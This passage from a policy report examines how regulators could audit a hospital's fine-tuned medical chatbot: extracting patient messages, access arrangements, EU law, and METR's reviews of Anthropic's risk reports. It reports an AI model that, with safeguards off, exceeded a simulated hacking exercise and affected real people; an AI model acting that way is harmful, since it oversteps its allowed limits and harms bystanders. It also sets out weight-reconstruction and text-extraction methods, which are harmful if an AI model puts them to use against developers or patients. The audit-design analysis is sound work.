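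Privacy also depends on who can read the messages. The hospital could show the dataset to one inspector who has a duty of secrecy, or let the regulator search it in a secure environment. The published weights are permanently available to everyone, and people may find better ways to extract text from them. It could be worse for patients if any stranger can extract 1,000 messages than if one inspector reads 20,000.

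If the weights are already public, giving the regulator a copy exposes nobody further. Any added risk comes from what the regulator does with the copy, such as collecting extracted messages in one file or publishing the prompts that extract them. If the hospital has kept the chatbot private, handing over the weights creates a new risk, but usually a smaller one than handing over the messages.

Membership inference recovers no text, but the regulator still shouldn't announce which named patients' messages came from the HIV clinic.

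### Handling recovered records

An auditor who extracts a real message is processing health data and needs a legal basis. Pesch argues that developers and users of language models can study these risks on the basis of legitimate interests, and where applicable the special rules for research, if they sufficiently reduce the danger to the people concerned. An outside auditor's position is less certain. The HmbBfDI warned in 2024 that deliberately getting around a model's technical protections might be illegal under German law. The auditor should therefore have written permission or a legal mandate before starting.

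The auditor can avoid recovering much real text. If the hospital planted random numbers in the training data, the auditor can measure how many of them the chatbot reveals, without using any patient's messages. A patient who complains can agree to a test of her own messages. For other patients, the hospital could run the auditor's test on its own computers and tell the auditor only how many messages the chatbot completed.

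Reporting a rate instead of the texts protects patients, but the rate needs a margin of error. If the chatbot completes none of 300 randomly chosen messages, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent (the usual 95 per cent upper limit is roughly 3/300), or 200 of 20,000 messages. A low rate also doesn't satisfy the EDPB's test, which applies to every person in the data, so the auditor should separately test the patients at greatest risk, such as those who wrote often or have rare conditions. The public report should leave out results for very small groups, because "one of one patients with this disease" identifies someone.

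The auditor has to keep some evidence in case the hospital disputes the finding. They could encrypt the extracted messages, limit who can open them, and delete them when the case is over. Storing only a hash of each message is safer for long texts but offers little protection for short ones. There are only 100 million possible eight-digit patient numbers, so a computer can hash them all and find the one that matches.

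Prompts need the same care as the messages they extract. If the audit report prints the opening words that make the chatbot reproduce a patient's message, any reader with the weights can recover the rest. The auditor can describe the method publicly and give the working prompts only to the hospital and the regulator. The hospital should then tell the affected patients, because it can remove the chatbot from its own website but can't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

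## What access should an audit regime give?

The hospital published its chatbot's weights, so the regulator can study them without asking for permission. Most leading developers keep their best models private, and the hospital might do the same with its next version. The regulator would then depend on the access the hospital offers or the law requires.

### Lending a model without handing it over

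*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an option between publishing a model and keeping it secret. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets outsiders use the model through a controlled interface. The controls limit who may use the model and for what purpose, and they stop users from altering the model or building their own version to get around those limits. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example. Users sent text to the model over the internet, and OpenAI approved their applications and could block anyone who broke its rules.

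Shevlane starts from the fact that a file of weights is both information and a tool. Structured access lets people use the tool without giving them the information. A developer that hands over the file can't take it back, and the recipient can pass it on. The hospital has this problem because it published its chatbot's weights. If it had kept them private, it could shut off access as soon as someone found that the chatbot reveals patients' messages.

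Structured access can also cover a model's internals. Shevlane suggests that a researcher could write an analysis program and send it to the developer, who would run it on the model and return the results. In 2022, it was an open question how much analysis a developer could allow before the results revealed enough to rebuild the model.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published safety research and interviewed researchers to find out what access outside researchers need. They proposed "minimal sufficient access", which means enough for the project and no more. Most tests of what a model can do required only the ability to sample its outputs, preferably after fine-tuning. Explaining why a model behaves as it does required more information, including some access to the training data. Researchers who study models' internals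 needed the most access, and they disagreed about whether an interface could support their work while hiding the values of the weights.

Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build research interfaces with features that ordinary customers often lack. The regulator could use most of them. Token probabilities would let it test the patient's message against matched controls. Access to related models would let it compare the chatbot with its base model. If old versions stayed available, the hospital could not replace the chatbot halfway through the audit. Bucknall and Trager would give the most sensitive access only to the most trusted researchers, and suggest that a board independent of the developer's research could decide on requests.

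### Running tests on the developer's computers

An interface can let the auditor run any program they write, as long as nobody copies the weights. Casper and colleagues describe one arrangement in which the auditor first gets mock versions of the model and data. The regulator could develop its membership test on a small public model and some invented messages. The hospital would then run the finished program on the real chatbot and return a single p-value.

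The difficulty is that results can reveal weights. Take one unit in a network that multiplies two incoming activations by its two weights and adds the products:

output = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂

If the activations (1, 0) give an output of 3, then w₁ is 3. If (1, 1) gives 5, then w₂ is 2. For a unit with 8,000 incoming activations, an auditor could work out all the weights from about 8,000 suitably different readings, and the same readings would reveal the weights of every other unit in the layer. Each token of text supplies one reading, so a few long documents might be enough. Rounding the readings would make both the copied weights and the auditor's measurements less exact. Casper and colleagues warn of this kind of reconstruction and want a procedure in which a developer can object to a particular request and someone else decides.

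A limit on the total size of the results also helps. A model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 140 GB, so an auditor limited to 1 GB of results can't take even 1 per cent of the file. The limit doesn't stop distillation, which needs far less data. Bucknall and Trager note that even plain sampling can help outsiders imitate a model cheaply. Black-box access therefore carries some risk of copying too.

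The auditor also has to trust the developer to run the program on the right model. A dishonest hospital could run the regulator's test on a cleaner version of the chatbot. It could also keep the regulator's questions and train the next version to answer exactly those questions well.

### Supervised rooms

The auditor can instead visit the developer and work on a computer that holds the weights but has no outside connection. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, who examine facilities in person.

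An auditor in such a room can use each result to choose the next test, without waiting for the developer to approve each program. The hospital could also put its training messages on that computer. The regulator could then extract a suspicious passage from the chatbot and search for it in the training messages, and no patient's message would leave the building.

Auditing a model in a room at the developer's site is expensive, since the auditor has to travel and the developer has to provide computers and supervision. It also works poorly for some audits. AuditBench runs its investigating agent thousands of times, which takes a lot of computing power, and the agent is itself a model that might belong to one of the developer's competitors. Because the developer controls the site, the auditor still needs a way to confirm that the model in the room is the one the public uses.

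### Secure hardware

Some processors can keep a program's memory encrypted while it runs and issue a signed statement of which program and files they loaded. The hospital could load its encrypted weights onto such a machine, and the regulator could load its encrypted questions, so neither would see the other's material. The signed statement would include a hash of the weights, which the regulator could compare with a hash from the servers that answer patients. Shevlane lists a related technique, in which a model works properly only with a secret key that trusted hardware can store.

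This reduces the need to trust the hospital, but both sides have to trust the processor's manufacturer. A design flaw, or an attacker with physical access to the machine, could expose the weights. The results can still leak information as described above, because encryption protects the calculation but not its output. The signed statement identifies the weights but doesn't show which data produced them.

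### Contracts, and what they can't undo

Financial auditors routinely see their clients' secrets. Casper and colleagues point to three protections that AI auditors could borrow: training and contract clauses on confidentiality, clear terms for each engagement, and legal rules against conflicts of interest. They argue that these could reduce the risk of a leak to about that posed by the developer's own staff. Employees may even pose a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly recruit them.

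A contract can set penalties for a leak, but it can't recover stolen weights or stop thieves who have no connection to either side. Every organisation that holds sensitive material gives those thieves another target. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two incidents at METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to public models and used it heavily. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers got no sensitive information in either case. If METR had been storing a developer's weights, a similar mistake could have been much more serious. This is a good reason to keep the weights on the developer's servers and run the tests there.

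Testing can also do harm without any theft. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a simulated hacking exercise with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer allows internet access by default in such tests. An auditor who is allowed to remove a model's safeguards needs a secure place to run it, regardless of who owns the computers.

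### Three positions on how much access is enough

Casper and colleagues hold that rigorous audits need white-box access and information about how the developer built the model. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so black-box tests easily miss rare failures. Documentation of the developer's fine-tuning settings can also save an auditor weeks or months of work on a large model. Casper and colleagues worry that a poor audit can persuade the public that a dangerous system is safe. They also expect that if black-box audits become the norm, regulators may write them into the rules.

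Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the necessary minimum. They give several practical reasons:

- A harmful reply is direct evidence about the system, while a pattern in its activations is open to interpretation.
- The developer doesn't have to reveal its data or methods.
- The same test works on different systems, and still works after the developer changes how it trains them.
- Testing costs less, so auditors can repeat it often.

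Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't establish a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. Their disagreement with Casper and colleagues is therefore mostly about where to start. They would begin with black-box access and add more when the audit question requires it.

To decide how much more, they treat an audit as a statistical test. The regulator first states what it will presume and how much error it can accept, and then works out what evidence it needs. Suppose it wants a 95 per cent chance of catching a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose in one reply out of 1,000. The chance of seeing at least one such reply in n random questions is

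1 − 0.999ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in one reply in 1,000, a regulator needs to ask about 3,000 questions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. An interface that allowed only 1,000 questions would be inadequate, because the chance would be just 63 per cent. If the regulator cared about a behaviour that occurs in one reply in a million, it would need about 3 million questions. It would then have a good case for asking for access to gradients or fine-tuning, which can direct the search.

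The outcome of an audit depends as much on who has the burden of proof as on the test results. If the law presumes that the hospital left the HIV clinic's messages out of its training data, the regulator has to find evidence that it used them, and the presumption stands if a membership test fails to detect them. If the hospital has to prove that it left them out, it must open its training data to the regulator, because no test on the weights can prove that.

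Developers cite security and trade secrets as reasons to limit access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's answer is to keep this information from the public but show it to selected evaluators. Others have argued against deeper access altogether. Casper and colleagues cite a 2021 submission to the EU in which Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated, and note that developers may also resist scrutiny because it could expose flaws and lead to lawsuits.

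The security argument is a strong reason not to give auditors copies of the weights, but a much weaker reason to stop them from running tests on the developer's own computers. Such testing protects trade secrets less well than it protects the weights, because an auditor who learns how a company trains its models will still know it after the audit ends.

Structured access also lets the developer decide who may examine the model. Shevlane acknowledges the criticism that this concentrates power, but replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, including a minimum level of access for outside researchers. The online essay *Model access for third-parties* goes further, arguing that outside safety researchers and auditors should have access to the same models as a developer's employees, partly so that they can use them for safety work. This would also help with audits, since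 the investigator is now often an AI agent.

### Matching the access to the question

The terms "black-box" and "white-box" are too imprecise for an audit rule, because many of the regulator's questions depend on something other than the model. The table lists the least access with which an auditor could usefully answer each question.

| Question | Least access that can answer it | What may stay unsettled |
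|---|---|---|
| Does the chatbot recommend dangerous doses? | Thousands of queries, or fine-tuning for rarer cases | Whether very rare cases exist |
| Does it take women's chest pain less seriously? | Queries in pairs that differ only in the patient's sex | Why it does so |
| Does it have a behaviour that nobody disclosed? | Control of the exact input, including the chat template; base model plus weights can help | Whether other behaviours remain |
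| What was the fine-tuning data about? | Token probabilities from the chatbot and its base model | Exact proportions, and details that appeared once |
| Did the hospital train on this patient's message? | Token probabilities, the message and matched controls | A negative result proves little |
| Could a stranger extract the message? | The same access as the stranger, and the message to check against | Whether a better method would succeed |
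| Did the hospital leave out the HIV clinic? | Queries to the full training data and its source records, plus evidence that this data produced the weights | Messages missing from the records |
| Where did a harmful behaviour come from? | The training data, with a record of who wrote each reply | Which examples actually caused it |
| Did the hospital use differential privacy as it claims? | Training code and logs | Whether they belong to the released model |
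| Did the patients consent? | Consent records, with no access to the model | Whether the records are genuine |

Some useful access is easy for a developer to provide. AuditBench's three best tools, for example, need only control of the exact input. A regime that limited auditors to the public chat window would rule out those tools. Token probabilities are also easy to provide, and without them the regulator would lose its most sensitive test for the patient's message.

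Full access to the weights, by contrast, gives auditors little help with the last four rows. A hospital could let the regulator download its chatbot's weights, call this complete transparency, and still avoid every question about where the training data came from.

### What the law allows in December 2026

In the EU, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model to judge whether its developer complies with the Act, if the information the Commission has requested from the developer is not enough. The Commission can also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to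 fine a developer that refuses access, up to the same limits as for failing to publish a training-data summary.

Article 92 mentions neither weights nor training data by name, but its phrase "technical means and tools" may well be broad enough to cover tests on the weights. To learn about the data, the Commission can use Article 91, which lets it request documentation and other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission could combine these powers. If a developer's public summary of its training data left out a disputed source, the Commission could request token probabilities and use them to compare documents from that source with matched controls.

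Article 92 probably doesn't cover the hospital. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a model developer's duties only if the modification uses at least roughly a third of the computing power of the original training. Fine-tuning on 20,000 messages uses far less, so the Commission could evaluate the base model but not the hospital's version of it.

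The GDPR, an older law, is more useful here. Article 58 lets a data protection authority demand all the personal data and other information it needs from an organisation, and gives it access to premises and equipment under national procedures. The authority could inspect the hospital's training messages and find out which clinic they came from. It could do this even if the weights don't count as personal data, because the messages certainly do.

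The EU's July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds voluntary commitments for developers of the most capable models. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to bring in independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when they can't find qualified ones. The code calls for appropriate access but doesn't specify what that means, so two developers could both follow it and give evaluators quite different access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

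Government institutes such as AISI have mostly tested models by agreement with the developers. These agreements can give them unusual access, as in the test of Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, but the developer can usually set the terms of the test.

Recent international and industry pledges are looser. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate", with no deadlines (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Anthropic also mentions a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Neither agreement would help a regulator if a developer refused its request.

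### What withheld evidence changed

METR's work with Anthropic shows how much an evaluator's conclusions can depend on access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judged the risk to be low that its models might cause a catastrophe by acting on aims that nobody intended them to have. METR reviewed this part of the report using the internal version, which included material that Anthropic had removed for the public.

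In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer with only the public version would have formed too favourable a view, and so would one with only the weights, which contain no record of how a company monitors its models.

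Under the terms of the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could redact their review or stop them from publishing it. According to the review, which is readers' only source for this, Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced a different arrangement that would give METR access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR evaluators would work at the company and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another part of the same risk report, on AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low,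 but it also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, and it included a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

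The public can read METR's conclusions but can't check much of the reasoning behind them. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible explanation, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain how to interpret it even with full access. A second evaluator with the same access would therefore be useful, since it might interpret the evidence differently.

### What an audit report should disclose about access

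Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access and methods the auditor had. For example, finding no leaked messages is stronger evidence after a month with the weights and 10,000 candidate texts than after 500 questions in a chat window.

The report should identify the exact version of the model, ideally by a hash of its weights, and explain how the auditor confirmed that the public uses the same version. It should give the number of queries, the filters that were active, and whether the auditor could control the exact input, see probabilities, read activations or fine-tune the model. If the developer ran the tests or could see the auditor's questions, the report should say so. For a membership test, it should describe where the controls came from and give the false-positive rate.

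The audit report should also list what the auditor asked for and didn't get. If the hospital refused to let the regulator search its source records, the report should note this next to any conclusion about the HIV clinic, because a reader might otherwise assume the regulator had searched them and found nothing.

METR's reports offer useful models of disclosure. In February 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, including passages that ordinary readers had not seen, and its review listed public and non-public evidence separately (METR, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. An audit law could require a similar statement, along with disclosure of who paid for the audit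 and whether the developer could delay, edit or block the report.
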